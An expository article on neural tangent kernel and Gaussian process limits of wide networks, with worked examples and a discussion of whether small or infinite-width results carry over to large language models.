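# The neural tangent kernel and Gaussian process limits, and whether small-network results hold for large models

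## Why small networks and infinite ones are used to study large models

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the function fits a set of examples. The language models behind today's chatbots have billions of these numbers, and no theory yet predicts in detail what training will do to a network of that size. Researchers therefore study large models indirectly, either by training small networks and applying the findings to larger ones, or by analyzing networks with infinitely many units in every layer, which turn out to be simpler than finite ones. Two well-known results about infinite networks are that before training, such a network is a Gaussian process, a standard object in statistics, and that under one choice of scaling, its training is regression with a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel. Researchers still dispute how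 much either approach can establish about the largest models.

### Networks and gradient descent

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a learning system into an architecture, a dataset, a loss and a learning rule. The architecture is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input (the pixels of an image, say) and θ is the list of all the adjustable numbers, or parameters. A small example has one layer of hidden units between input and output:

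f(x; θ) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + aₙφ(wₙ·x)

Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to it. A common φ keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the sum of the units' results, weighted by a. The width, n, is the number of units in a layer. Deeper networks feed the results of one layer into the next, and depth is the number of layers. Language models have a more complicated layout, but width and depth mean much the same in them.

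The loss L(θ) measures how badly the function fits the data; when the task is to predict a number, it is typically the average squared error. Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each update goes the other way:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Training is slow if η is tiny, and a large η overshoots and can increase the loss. In practice, each step uses a small batch of the examples instead of all of them (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*).

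Training starts from random parameters, usually drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution whose spread the researcher chooses. The parameters are random because hidden units that began with identical weights would receive identical updates and stay identical. As a result, two runs of the same training procedure with different random seeds end in different networks. In feature learning, training changes what the hidden units respond to, as when a unit that began with random weights comes to detect edges in images.

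### Kernels, kernel regression and Gaussian processes

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's 2006 textbook on Gaussian processes, uses the squared exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−½|x − x′|²), as its running example. This kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows.

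Kernel regression predicts by adding up similarities to the training examples, each with its own weight. Suppose there are two known points: at input 0 the value is 1, and at input 2 the value is 3. What is the value at input 1? The prediction has the form

f(x) = α₁k(0, x) + α₂k(2, x)

and the weights must make it pass through both known points. The similarity between 0 and 2 is exp(−2), about 0.135, so the two conditions are α₁ + 0.135α₂ = 1 and 0.135α₁ + α₂ = 3. They give α₁ ≈ 0.61 and α₂ ≈ 2.92. Input 1 has a similarity of about 0.61 to each known point, and the prediction comes out at 0.61 × (0.61 + 2.92), or 2.14 before rounding. A straight line would have given 2. With more examples the recipe is the same, with one equation per example. If the observations are noisy, adding a constant to the diagonal of the table of similarities stops the curve from chasing every point.

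A Gaussian process gives the same prediction but starts by treating the unknown function as a random draw. In the textbook's definition, a Gaussian process is a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the variables are the function's values at all possible inputs, and the kernel gives their covariances, which shrink toward zero as the inputs get farther apart. If the mean is zero before any data are seen, conditioning on the two known points gives an expected value of 2.14 at input 1, as before, and a variance of about 0.35, which measures the prediction's uncertainty. At input 10, far from both points, the prediction returns to 0 and the variance to its starting value of 1. The variance depends on where the known inputs lie, but not on the values observed there.

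Theorists like kernel methods because they are well understood. The answer comes from solving linear equations, so it doesn't depend on a random seed or on where gradient descent ends up. The computation grows with the cube of the number of examples, so Rasmussen and Williams, who had 44,484 training measurements of a robot arm, used an approximation built on 4,096 of them.

Every kernel also corresponds to a linear model on fixed features. A network would be such a model if training changed only its output weights *a* and left its hidden units fixed, and kernel regression would then describe it exactly. Ordinary training changes the hidden units too. *Regression* notes in passing that these adaptive models are much harder to analyze, except in the limit of infinitely many hidden units.

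### What it costs to study a large model directly

Simon and colleagues point out that a deep learning researcher can, in principle, record every weight, gradient and loss value. For large models, the cost makes this difficult.

An experimenter who wants to know what a change to the training recipe does, such as a lower learning rate, would ideally train several models with the change and several without it, then compare the averages. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) note in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that frontier language models take tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips used for training), and that developers make design decisions at a scale where they can train a model only once. Developers themselves rely on experiments other than the final training run. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, and about $500 million of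 that went to the final training runs of released models, according to an estimate that Denain and Wu (2026) recount in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and other work, which the estimate does not separate.

As models get larger, repeated training runs are the first thing researchers give up. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten runs at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and went no larger because they lacked the computing power. Most runs of a given size agreed closely, but two of the ten at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in the loss and ended with unusual accuracy. Someone who had trained only one of those two could not have known it was an outlier. Repeated runs at larger sizes are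 rare, though another group trained ten models of 7 billion parameters.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies training on artificial symbol sequences before ordinary text. Its main experiments rely on single runs because the 3-billion-parameter part alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text. The paper also checked one configuration with three seeds. The average gain on downstream tasks stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 points, while the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run would have estimated the downstream gain fairly well but not the effect on grammar.

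Many quantities in optimisation theory also take a lot of computation to measure even once. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, so researchers estimate its largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, explain that this can take hundreds of iterations and that some of the fast code used in modern training doesn't support the second derivatives required. They say most studies of sharpness stay near 10 million parameters. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) used an indirect estimate for its billion-parameter models and compared that estimate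 with the true sharpness on a model with 14 million parameters.

Such measurements are becoming possible on larger models. Kalra and colleagues propose a measure that takes less compute and apply it to models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) cites estimates of the Hessian's spectrum for models of 10 to 70 billion parameters, although such work is awkward when parameters are split across machines, as they usually are. The neural tangent kernel of a finite network is also hard to compute, because it requires the gradient of each output with respect to every parameter, for every example. *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), which offers faster algorithms, describes the computation as "notoriously expensive".

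### Extrapolating along size

To avoid the cost of training a large model, researchers can train models of several small sizes, measure something in each, and project the result to a larger, untested size. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls the use of small experiments to predict large models "ubiquitous" in language model development. The crudest version assumes that an effect is the same at every size, while a more careful one fits how the effect changes with size. Scaling laws are the familiar example of the second approach. Within one family of models, the loss falls as a power of model size, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and developers extend that line to predict the loss of larger models.

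Predicting the behavior of large models from small ones has worked well for some purposes. König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with a thousandth of the computing power. They also cite failures. Several groups found that a scaling law for model and dataset size holds only while the composition of the training data stays the same, and comparisons of datasets using small models can be misleading once other training settings change. Some abilities are absent in small models, and scores stay at chance until training reaches a large compute budget, so the small models show no trend to extrapolate.

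Inferring a large model's behavior from small ones requires that the quantity being studied exist at small size, that the rest of the recipe stay fixed or change by a known rule, and that the pattern continue past the last measurement. König and colleagues treat this as a question of external validity, which is whether a genuine effect in one setting holds in another. They argue that experiments with small models alone cannot settle it. More seeds and cleaner controls make the small-scale result more certain, but only a run at larger scale tests the projection.

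In PolyPythias, accuracy dropped between roughly the 10,000th and the 100,000th training step in the four smaller model sizes (14 to 160 million parameters), but not at 410 million. A researcher who tested only the smaller models might have taken the drop for a general feature of long training, though they could have suspected otherwise because it was worst in the smallest models. Other measurements in the same suite, such as how fast internal representations shift during training, followed similar paths at every size.

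### Treating a large model as nearly infinite

The other approach is to calculate how a network of infinite width behaves. Physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles and then apply it to a real container of gas, and Simon and colleagues offer this as the model for infinite-width theory. The approach can work because a unit deep in a network adds up contributions from all the units in the layer before it, and the random part of an average of n independent terms shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, to about 10% of its single-term size for a hundred terms and 1% for ten thousand. At infinite width the fluctuations vanish, so a theorist can describe the population of units without tracking any one of them.

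Applying a result about infinite networks to a real network requires assuming that the real network approximates the infinite one. Simon and colleagues call this assumption the Discretization Hypothesis. They compare it to solving an equation numerically on a grid, where a finer grid brings the result closer to the true continuous solution. Greater width and depth would correspond to a finer grid. They acknowledge that nobody has stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it, and they say that a general benefit from finite size would refute it if no other means could provide that benefit.

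Even if the hypothesis holds, the theorist must choose the right limit. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) treats the infinite-width results as controlled approximations, each with its own range of validity. Different rules for shrinking the initial weights as width grows give limits that behave quite differently. The limit also depends on what else grows. With a fixed dataset and unlimited parameters, a network can fit every training example perfectly, and the theory no longer captures the improvement with model size that scaling laws describe. Developers increase data and parameters together, so a correct theorem about the fixed-data limit may not apply to the models they train.

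Researchers can derive predictions from an infinite-width theory before training any network, whereas extrapolation requires results from trained networks. They can then check whether networks approach those predictions as width grows, usually with small networks. Hyperparameter transfer also combines theory with small networks, because engineers tune settings such as the learning rate on small networks and use infinite-width theory to rescale them for larger ones.

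### The puzzle about width

If finite networks approximate infinite ones, the approximation should improve with width. The largest language models are among the widest networks anyone trains, so an infinite-width theory should describe them better than it describes narrower networks.

Greater width alone has not made the kernel theory a good description of how large models train. In the limit that yields the neural tangent kernel, the hidden representations barely change during training, although the output changes a great deal, so the network learns no features. Real networks do learn features, and models confined to the kernel limit often need far more examples than real networks do. Lavie and colleagues write that networks in practice often operate far from this limit. Simon and colleagues allow that the fine-tuning of language models may come close to it, but conclude that it is probably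 the wrong infinite-width limit to study.

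## Random wide networks as Gaussian processes

An untrained network has random weights, so the function it computes is also random. As the network gets wider, the central limit theorem implies that the distribution of this function approaches a Gaussian process, usually called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). Radford Neal showed this for one hidden layer in the 1990s, and two groups extended the result to deep networks in 2017 and 2018.

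### One hidden layer

If every weight in the small network f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + aₙφ(wₙ·x) is drawn independently from a distribution with mean zero, then for a fixed input x the n terms of the sum are independent and follow the same distribution. Each term has mean zero because its output weight a does. If each a has variance σ²/n, the sum has variance σ²E[φ(w·x)²] at every width, where E is the average over random draws of w. Without the division by n, the output would grow like √n. By the central limit theorem, f(x) approaches a Gaussian distribution as n grows, even though φ is nonlinear and the individual terms need not be Gaussian.

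The same reasoning covers several inputs at once. For two inputs x and x′, the pair (f(x), f(x′)) is a sum of n independent pairs, and the multivariate form of the theorem makes it jointly Gaussian. Products of two different output weights average zero, so only products within the same unit contribute to the covariance:

k(x, x′) = σ²E[φ(w·x)φ(w·x′)]

In the infinite-width limit, a random network's outputs on any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, so the function it computes is a Gaussian process. If the units' activations are never negative, the kernel's value for two inputs is high when the same random units respond strongly to both.

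Neal proved convergence but gave no formula for the kernel. According to *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022), Williams derived closed forms for several choices of φ in 1997. The convergence argument requires finite variances. If the weights have infinite variance, a few very large terms can dominate the sum however many units there are, and according to the review *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021), the limit is then a heavy-tailed α-stable process.

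### Deeper networks

In a deep network, the second hidden layer receives the first layer's outputs in place of the raw input. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, handle this by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. Once the first layer is infinite, the sums that enter the second layer's units are independent draws from a Gaussian process, so the next layer again adds up independent terms. Each layer's kernel then follows from the one before:

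k_l(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w²E[φ(u)φ(v)]

Here u and v are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances k_{l−1}(x, x) and k_{l−1}(x′, x′), and covariance k_{l−1}(x, x′). The weights have variance σ_w² divided by the width of the preceding layer, and the biases, constants added to each unit's sum, have variance σ_b². The recursion starts from k₀(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w²(x·x′)/d for inputs with d coordinates. Each step uses only the two variances and the covariance from the previous layer, so the kernel of a 50-layer network can be computed with 50 small calculations per pair of inputs, without building the network.

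Widening the layers one at a time simplifies the mathematics, but in practice all the layers are wide and finite. The units of the second layer are then not independent, because they all take input from the same finite set of first-layer units. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the same limit holds when all the layers grow together, even at different rates. Their proof replaces independence with exchangeability, a weaker property which means that shuffling the units of a layer leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This lets them use a 1958 version of the central limit theorem that covers exchangeable terms. Their theorem applies to Gaussian weights and any fixed depth, and it requires a continuous φ that satisfies |φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u| for some constants c and m, as nearly all common activation functions do.

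Matthews and colleagues tested how wide a network must be to closely match the Gaussian process. They fed ten inputs through 2,000 random networks and compared the outputs with 2,000 draws from the Gaussian process. The discrepancy shrank with width at every depth they tried, but deeper networks had a larger discrepancy at a given width.

### Two inputs at right angles

The recursion is easy to follow by hand when φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose σ_w² = 2, there are no biases, and the two inputs have equal length and are at right angles to each other. Their dot product is zero, so u and v start with correlation 0 and, being jointly Gaussian, are independent. We scale u and v to have variance 1.

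The ReLU output φ(u) is never negative, and its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Because u and v are independent, the average of φ(u)φ(v) is 0.40 squared, or about 0.16. The average of φ(u)² is ½, because the ReLU sets half the draws to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The new correlation is therefore about 0.16/0.5, or 0.32, and its exact value is 1/π. The factor σ_w² = 2 doubles the averages of φ(u)φ(v) and φ(u)², so the variance returns to 1 and the next layer starts from the same scale.

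For a pair with correlation ρ, the general formula for the next layer's correlation is

ρ′ = [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ)ρ]/π

With ρ = 0.318, the square root is 0.948 and the arccosine is 1.247, which gives 0.49. The following layers give 0.60 and 0.68, and after ten layers the correlation is about 0.87. The correlation rises from its initial value of zero because every ReLU output is zero or positive, so the lists of hidden values for any two inputs point in broadly the same direction.

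The similarity of a pair of inputs that starts at 0.49 also drifts towards 1, reaching about 0.90 after ten layers. The similarities of the two pairs differ by 0.49 at the input but by less than 0.03 after ten layers. Kernel regression relies only on these similarities to distinguish inputs. Lee and colleagues explain that the only remaining information about the data is in the difference between the kernel and its limit at infinite depth, and that accuracy falls to chance when this difference becomes too small for the computer to represent. A random ReLU network of that depth computes nearly the same output for all inputs of equal length.

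Other functions φ can fail in the opposite direction, by making similar inputs less alike as depth increases. With the S-shaped tanh function, the outcome depends on the variances of the weights and biases. Biases that are large relative to the weights pull all inputs together, because every input shares the same random biases. Large weights push even similar inputs apart until every pair has the same low correlation, and a training example then provides almost no specific information about its neighbors. Along the boundary between these regimes, the correlations change much more slowly with depth. Lee and colleagues found that their Gaussian processes classified images best near this boundary. Their best tanh kernel for 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, had 50 layers. Very deep kernels can therefore work, but only with carefully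 chosen variances. Earlier work had found that the same boundary governs how deep a real network can be before gradient descent fails to train it.

### Exact Bayesian inference

The NNGP describes the untrained network exactly in the infinite-width limit. It also gives the result of one way of learning from data, Bayesian inference. This method starts with a prior distribution over the weights and reweights each setting of them by how probable it makes the training data, which gives the posterior. In principle, one could approximate the posterior by drawing a very large number of random networks and keeping the few that fit the data.

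At infinite width, this hopeless search has a closed-form answer, which is ordinary Gaussian process regression with the network's kernel in place of the squared exponential. For training inputs X with target values y and noise variance σ_ε², the average prediction at a new input x is

k(x, X)[k(X, X) + σ_ε²I]⁻¹y

where k(X, X) is the table of similarities among training inputs and I is the identity matrix. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) identifies this as the prediction of exact Bayesian inference in an infinitely wide network. No optimizer takes part in it.

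Matthews and colleagues compared the posteriors of finite Bayesian networks with those of the Gaussian process on six small datasets with between 3 and 100 training points. The networks had three hidden layers of 50 units and required a computationally intensive sampling method. The posteriors agreed closely on five of the datasets. One comparison with 100 points took 44 hours on ten processor cores for the network and seconds for the Gaussian process.

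Gradient descent on only the output weights, starting from zero and using squared error, amounts to kernel regression with the NNGP kernel. Ordinary training changes all the layers and, under a suitable scaling, leads to a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel.

### Why conditioning leaves the hidden units unchanged

In a wide random network with one hidden layer, if the hidden units are fixed and the output weights remain random, the outputs at the training inputs are Gaussian. Their covariances are proportional to the averages of φ(w·x)φ(w·x′) over the n units, and the probability of the training data depends on the hidden units only through these averages. At infinite width, the law of large numbers makes the averages the same for practically every random draw of the units. These draws all make the data equally probable, so by Bayes' rule the posterior distribution of the hidden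 units equals the prior.

The predictions still change because the output weights do. Conditioning on the training data moves the mean of the output weight aⱼ from zero to σ²/n times a sum of unit j's responses to the training inputs, with the α's of kernel regression as coefficients. In a layer of 10,000 units with σ = 1, an output weight has a typical random size of 0.01, and conditioning shifts its mean by on the order of 0.0001. Because each shift is aligned with its unit's responses, the 10,000 shifts add up to a change of order 1 in the output.

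Deeper networks behave the same way. *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods* (2021) writes the log-probability of each layer's table of similarities as a penalty for departing from the table that the recursion predicts. The penalty is proportional to the width, but the log-probability of the training targets does not grow with the width, so in the limit the penalty dominates and the tables do not depend on the targets. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for every hidden layer. It also points out that the outputs of an infinitely wide network are independent of one another, although they share all their hidden units, so evidence about one output does not improve the prediction of another.

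The limit also removes some differences between architectures. Convolutional networks for images apply the same weights at every position, which helps finite networks trained by gradient descent recognize an object wherever it appears. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (2018) proves that, in networks without pooling layers (which average or otherwise combine neighboring positions), the Gaussian process is the same with or without this weight sharing.

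Neal and David MacKay had already noted the loss of hidden features in the one-layer case. Matthews and colleagues consider the loss more serious for deep networks, because people generally credit deep learning's success to representations built over many layers.

### The claim that training samples from the posterior

Gradient descent and Bayesian inference are different procedures, but they could still arrive at similar functions. Stochastic gradient descent, the small-batch version, keeps moving around a minimum of the loss if its learning rate stays constant. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), with suitable settings the distribution of its positions approximates the posterior near that minimum. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states that the analogy is exact only if the noise from the batches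 is equally strong in all directions and constant over time. Huang and Deng observe that the noise in real training generally has neither property.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, make a bolder claim about whole functions and test it by brute force. They claim that two probabilities are roughly equal for each function f that labels the training set perfectly. The Bayesian probability, P_B(f), is the share of networks that compute f among randomly drawn networks that fit the training set. The training probability, P_SGD(f), is the share that compute f among networks that SGD has trained, from random starting points, until they make no training errors. If the claim is right, the bias toward functions that generalize well is already present in random networks, and SGD does little more than find a typical function that fits.

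Their main experiment trains a network to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The network has two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and is trained on 10,000 images. To make functions countable, Mingard and colleagues identify a function with its predictions on 100 test images, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They trained the network a million times and drew a million samples from the Bayesian posterior. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both cases. 913 functions appeared in both samples, and these accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples.

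The researchers approximated the finite network's Bayesian posterior with the NNGP throughout, because randomly drawn networks almost never fit 10,000 labels. In the main experiment, they treated the two classes as −1 and 1, sampled from the Gaussian process and kept only the sign. For cross-entropy, the loss more common in classification, no exact calculation exists, so they used a further approximation called expectation propagation. The match was looser with cross-entropy, and they suspect this approximation is the reason.

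They repeated the comparison on images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) with fully connected and convolutional networks, on film reviews with a recurrent network, and on a small set of radar measurements of the ionosphere. They also tried four other optimizers, and the probabilities stayed strongly correlated. Optimizer settings still made a smaller difference. With Adam on MNIST, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Although the neural tangent kernel is the theory of training, it matched SGD less closely than the NNGP did. Functions that made up about a third of the SGD runs never appeared among the kernel's samples.

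Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation for why the results of a gradient-based search should match these probabilities. Each function occupies some volume in parameter space, which P_B measures. These volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, so a function with a very large volume probably also has a very large set of starting points from which gradient descent reaches it. The match should therefore weaken when the volumes are less unequal, and a further experiment confirms this. With 20% of the MNIST training labels randomized, the functions common to both samples covered 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the SGD runs. SGD's test error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process.

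### Whether easy tasks are enough

All of these tasks are easy for methods without feature learning. The essay *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* argues that the result probably does not extend to complicated models and tasks, because Gaussian processes and trained networks tend to become less similar as tasks get harder. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks* had already reported that carefully tuned convolutional networks significantly outperformed their Gaussian processes on CIFAR-10. If SGD had found functions in proportion to their Bayesian probability on that task, the two would have had similar accuracy.

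Mingard and colleagues partly answer this by separating the question of why a network with more parameters than data generalizes at all from the question of how tuning improves a network that already generalizes. Their claim concerns the first question, and they expect optimizers and settings to produce the smaller differences that practitioners care about. They also found that the match on MNIST became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Their answer is reasonable for a gap of a percentage point on MNIST. It is less persuasive where the Gaussian process performs much worse than the trained network, because the random network's bias toward certain functions then no longer accounts for most of the trained network's performance.

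The results with randomized labels support the same conclusion. The explanation from volumes depends on a strong preference for functions that generalize well, and that preference is weaker on harder tasks, where the NNGP itself makes many errors. Testing this directly on such a task is difficult because the method needs the same function to turn up repeatedly, and doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of samples required. A million training runs for 100 images would become about a trillion for 200.

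### Likely functions and simple functions

Mingard and colleagues connect the Bayesian probability to simplicity. A function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Earlier work on random networks, drawing on a theorem of Leonid Levin, gives an upper bound on a function's probability that shrinks exponentially as its complexity grows, so a complicated function cannot be likely. If the rules behind real data tend to be simple, a network that favors simple functions should generalize.

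In the discussion under the essay, its author replies that the bound implies that every likely function is simple, but not that every simple function is likely. A network that could represent only straight-line boundaries between classes would satisfy the bound, since all its functions are simple, yet it would give zero probability to a rule as simple as "inside this circle". Ruling this out also requires a lower bound, so that a function of complexity C has a probability of at least about exp(−βC) for some constant β.

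Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that no computer can run. It weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. Because each simple hypothesis starts with a reasonable share of the probability, the method finds the right one after a bounded number of mistakes. A learner without that guarantee might need vast amounts of data for some simple rules. The essay's author accepts that these kernels can approximate any function on inputs of a fixed dimension, but suspects, without a proof, that they would need far too many examples to learn some simple functions.

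The experiments support only part of the stronger claim. Mingard and colleagues found that more probable functions on MNIST had lower complexity, which they estimated from the share of inputs close to a change in the predicted label. However, they created functions with different error rates by randomly flipping some of the correct test labels. This method produces accurate or noisy functions, but almost never a simple rule that disagrees with the correct labels, so the comparison could not have shown whether some simple rules are improbable.

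A defender in the discussion argued that random initialization supplies a simplicity prior, then proposed as a compromise a "pseudosimplicity prior", which favors simple functions but may give some important classes of them very little probability. The essay's author agreed with that description and thought any such weakness more likely belonged to the kernel models than to real networks, which would make the models a poor account of real networks. No one in the exchange offered a proof either way.

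The essay's other objection is that real networks are a useful starting point for related tasks, while wide networks drawn at random to fit the data would be of little use. In the wide limit, drawing such a network is Gaussian process regression, which leaves the hidden units unchanged. Another commenter replied that the relevant features might be combinations of many units, which can change even when each unit barely does. The author conceded that particular combinations do change, but argued that nearly all stay fixed. Mingard and colleagues compared only predictions, so their results do not show what the hidden units had learned, because two networks can agree on 100 test images and still have very different hidden units.

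### What finite width restores

The argument that hidden units stay unchanged depends on every random draw giving the same table of similarities. In a finite network the table varies a little from draw to draw, and Lee and colleagues show that its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Some draws therefore fit the training data slightly better than others. Conditioning on the data makes those draws more probable, which shifts the posterior towards hidden units that suit the task. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* traces this to correlations between neighboring layers, which vanish only at infinite width.

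Suppose one entry of the table has variance v/n under the prior, where n is the network's width, and the log-probability of the training data rises with slope s as that entry increases. If the entry is approximately Gaussian, multiplying the prior by the probability of the data shifts the entry's average by about vs/n. For v = 1, s = 10 and n = 1,000, the shift is about 0.01, which is small when entries are around 1. But the slope can grow with the number of training examples and outputs, and if it grows in proportion to the width, the shift doesn't vanish as the network gets wider. A limit that holds the data fixed while the width goes to infinity rules out this case by assumption.

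One of the six datasets in the comparison by Matthews and colleagues may show such an effect. The finite Bayesian network predicted the drag on a yacht's hull from six measurements clearly better than the Gaussian process did, although the researchers had chosen the variances to suit the Gaussian process. With a single dataset and 50 units per layer, they could not say whether adaptation of the hidden units was the reason. They list other ways to avoid the Gaussian limit, all of which break a condition of the central limit theorem: keeping some layers narrow, giving the hidden units infinite variance, or making the weights depend on one another.

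## Training as regression with a fixed kernel

When gradient descent trains every layer of a very wide network, the result is again kernel regression, but with the neural tangent kernel (NTK) instead of the NNGP kernel. The NTK measures how similarly the network's outputs on two inputs respond to changes in the parameters. Every network has an NTK, which normally changes during training as the parameters change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that it stays constant in one infinite-width limit, which turns training into a linear problem with an exact solution.

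### How a step on one example changes another output

Suppose a network takes one gradient step on a single example with input x₁ and target y₁, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(f(x₁) − y₁)². By the chain rule, the gradient of this loss is the error times the gradient of the output, so the parameters change by

Δθ = −η(f(x₁) − y₁)∇f(x₁)

where ∇ collects the derivatives with respect to all the parameters. The output on any other input x depends on the same parameters. If the step is small, that output shifts by about ∇f(x)·Δθ, which gives

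Δf(x) ≈ −η(f(x₁) − y₁)Θ(x, x₁), where Θ(x, x₁) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x₁)

The function Θ is the NTK. Θ(x, x₁) is large when the parameter changes that raise the output on x₁ also raise it on x. Suppose the output on x₁ is too low by 2, the learning rate is 0.1, and Θ(x, x₁) is 0.5. The step then raises the output on x by about 0.1. If Θ(x, x₁) were zero, the step would leave the output on x almost unchanged.

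With many training examples the effects add up. For infinitesimally small steps and a loss summed over the examples, the output on x follows

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θₜ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. For other losses, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output replaces the error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ.

The equation is exact under continuous-time gradient descent for any differentiable network, regardless of width, depth or architecture. Finite step sizes add corrections, and optimizers that rescale the gradient, such as Adam, need a modified kernel.

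The equation is hard to use for prediction because the kernel Θₜ depends on time. Halverson (2026) notes in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that the NTK is a sum over all the parameters, changes as they move, and depends on their random starting values. Predicting the outcome of training from the equation requires the kernel at every later moment, and in general the only way to get it is to run the training. The equation becomes useful for prediction if the kernel stays constant.

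### Why the kernel stays constant in a wide network

The network with one hidden layer can be written as

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼφ(wⱼ·x)

with every weight drawn from a Gaussian of variance 1. At initialization this is the same random function as one whose output weights have variance 1/n. Gradient descent treats the two differently, however, because the factor 1/√n now also multiplies the derivatives. This convention is the NTK parametrization. Differentiating with respect to all the weights gives

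Θ(x, x′) = (1/n) Σⱼ [φ(wⱼ·x)φ(wⱼ·x′) + aⱼ²φ′(wⱼ·x)φ′(wⱼ·x′)(x·x′)]

where φ′ is the slope of φ. The first term comes from the output weights and the second from the hidden weights. The kernel is an average of n independent random quantities with the same distribution, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value as the width grows. Two very wide networks with different random seeds have almost the same kernel.

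Training barely changes this average. In a layer of 10,000 units, the derivative of the output with respect to each weight is on the order of 0.01, so a weight of typical size 1 moves by roughly 0.01. These moves push the output in the same direction and together change it by an amount of order 1, so the hidden layer takes part in training even though no single unit changes much. Because the kernel is an average over the units, a change of about 1% in each unit changes the kernel by about 1% at most.

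Jacot and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks of any fixed depth. They use the NTK parametrization, keep the dataset fixed and let the hidden layers become infinitely wide one after another. They first show that the kernel at initialization converges to a deterministic limit, the infinite NTK, which depends on the depth, the function φ and the variances of the initial parameters. This requires only that the slope of φ be bounded. They then show that under continuous-time gradient descent the kernel stays at this limit up to any fixed time. This second result requires φ to have a bounded second derivative. It also requires the errors, added up over that time, to stay bounded, which holds for squared error because the errors only shrink. The ReLU does not have a bounded second derivative, but they thought this condition was probably unnecessary and used ReLU networks in their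 experiments.

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* restates the result in terms of parameters. It replaces the network with its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial parameters θ₀:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀)

This linearized model is nonlinear in the input x but linear in the parameters, so its NTK is constant. The paper proves that, for squared error, the gap between the network's output and the linearized model's remains on the order of 1/√n throughout training. The proof covers steps of finite size and layers that widen together. It assumes that the kernel has only positive eigenvalues on the training set and that the learning rate is below a stability limit. The result also holds for the usual parametrization if the learning rate shrinks as the width grows.

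The paper's experiments supported the theorem at practical widths. A residual network (one with shortcut connections between layers) with 1,024 channels per layer learned all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and its linearized version had similar loss and accuracy curves. In other tests, the gap between the network and its linearized version shrank with width but grew with dataset size, so a network wide enough for a few hundred examples may be too narrow for many thousands. The two models matched less closely under cross-entropy than under squared error. Under cross-entropy, some outputs keep growing instead of settling at a target, and the models could diverge widely late in training.

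### The infinite and the empirical NTK

The name NTK refers to two kernels, which differ for any finite network. The infinite NTK is the limit in the theorems, and a researcher can compute it from a formula without building a network. The empirical NTK is the dot product of one finite network's gradients. It varies with the random seed and changes during training.

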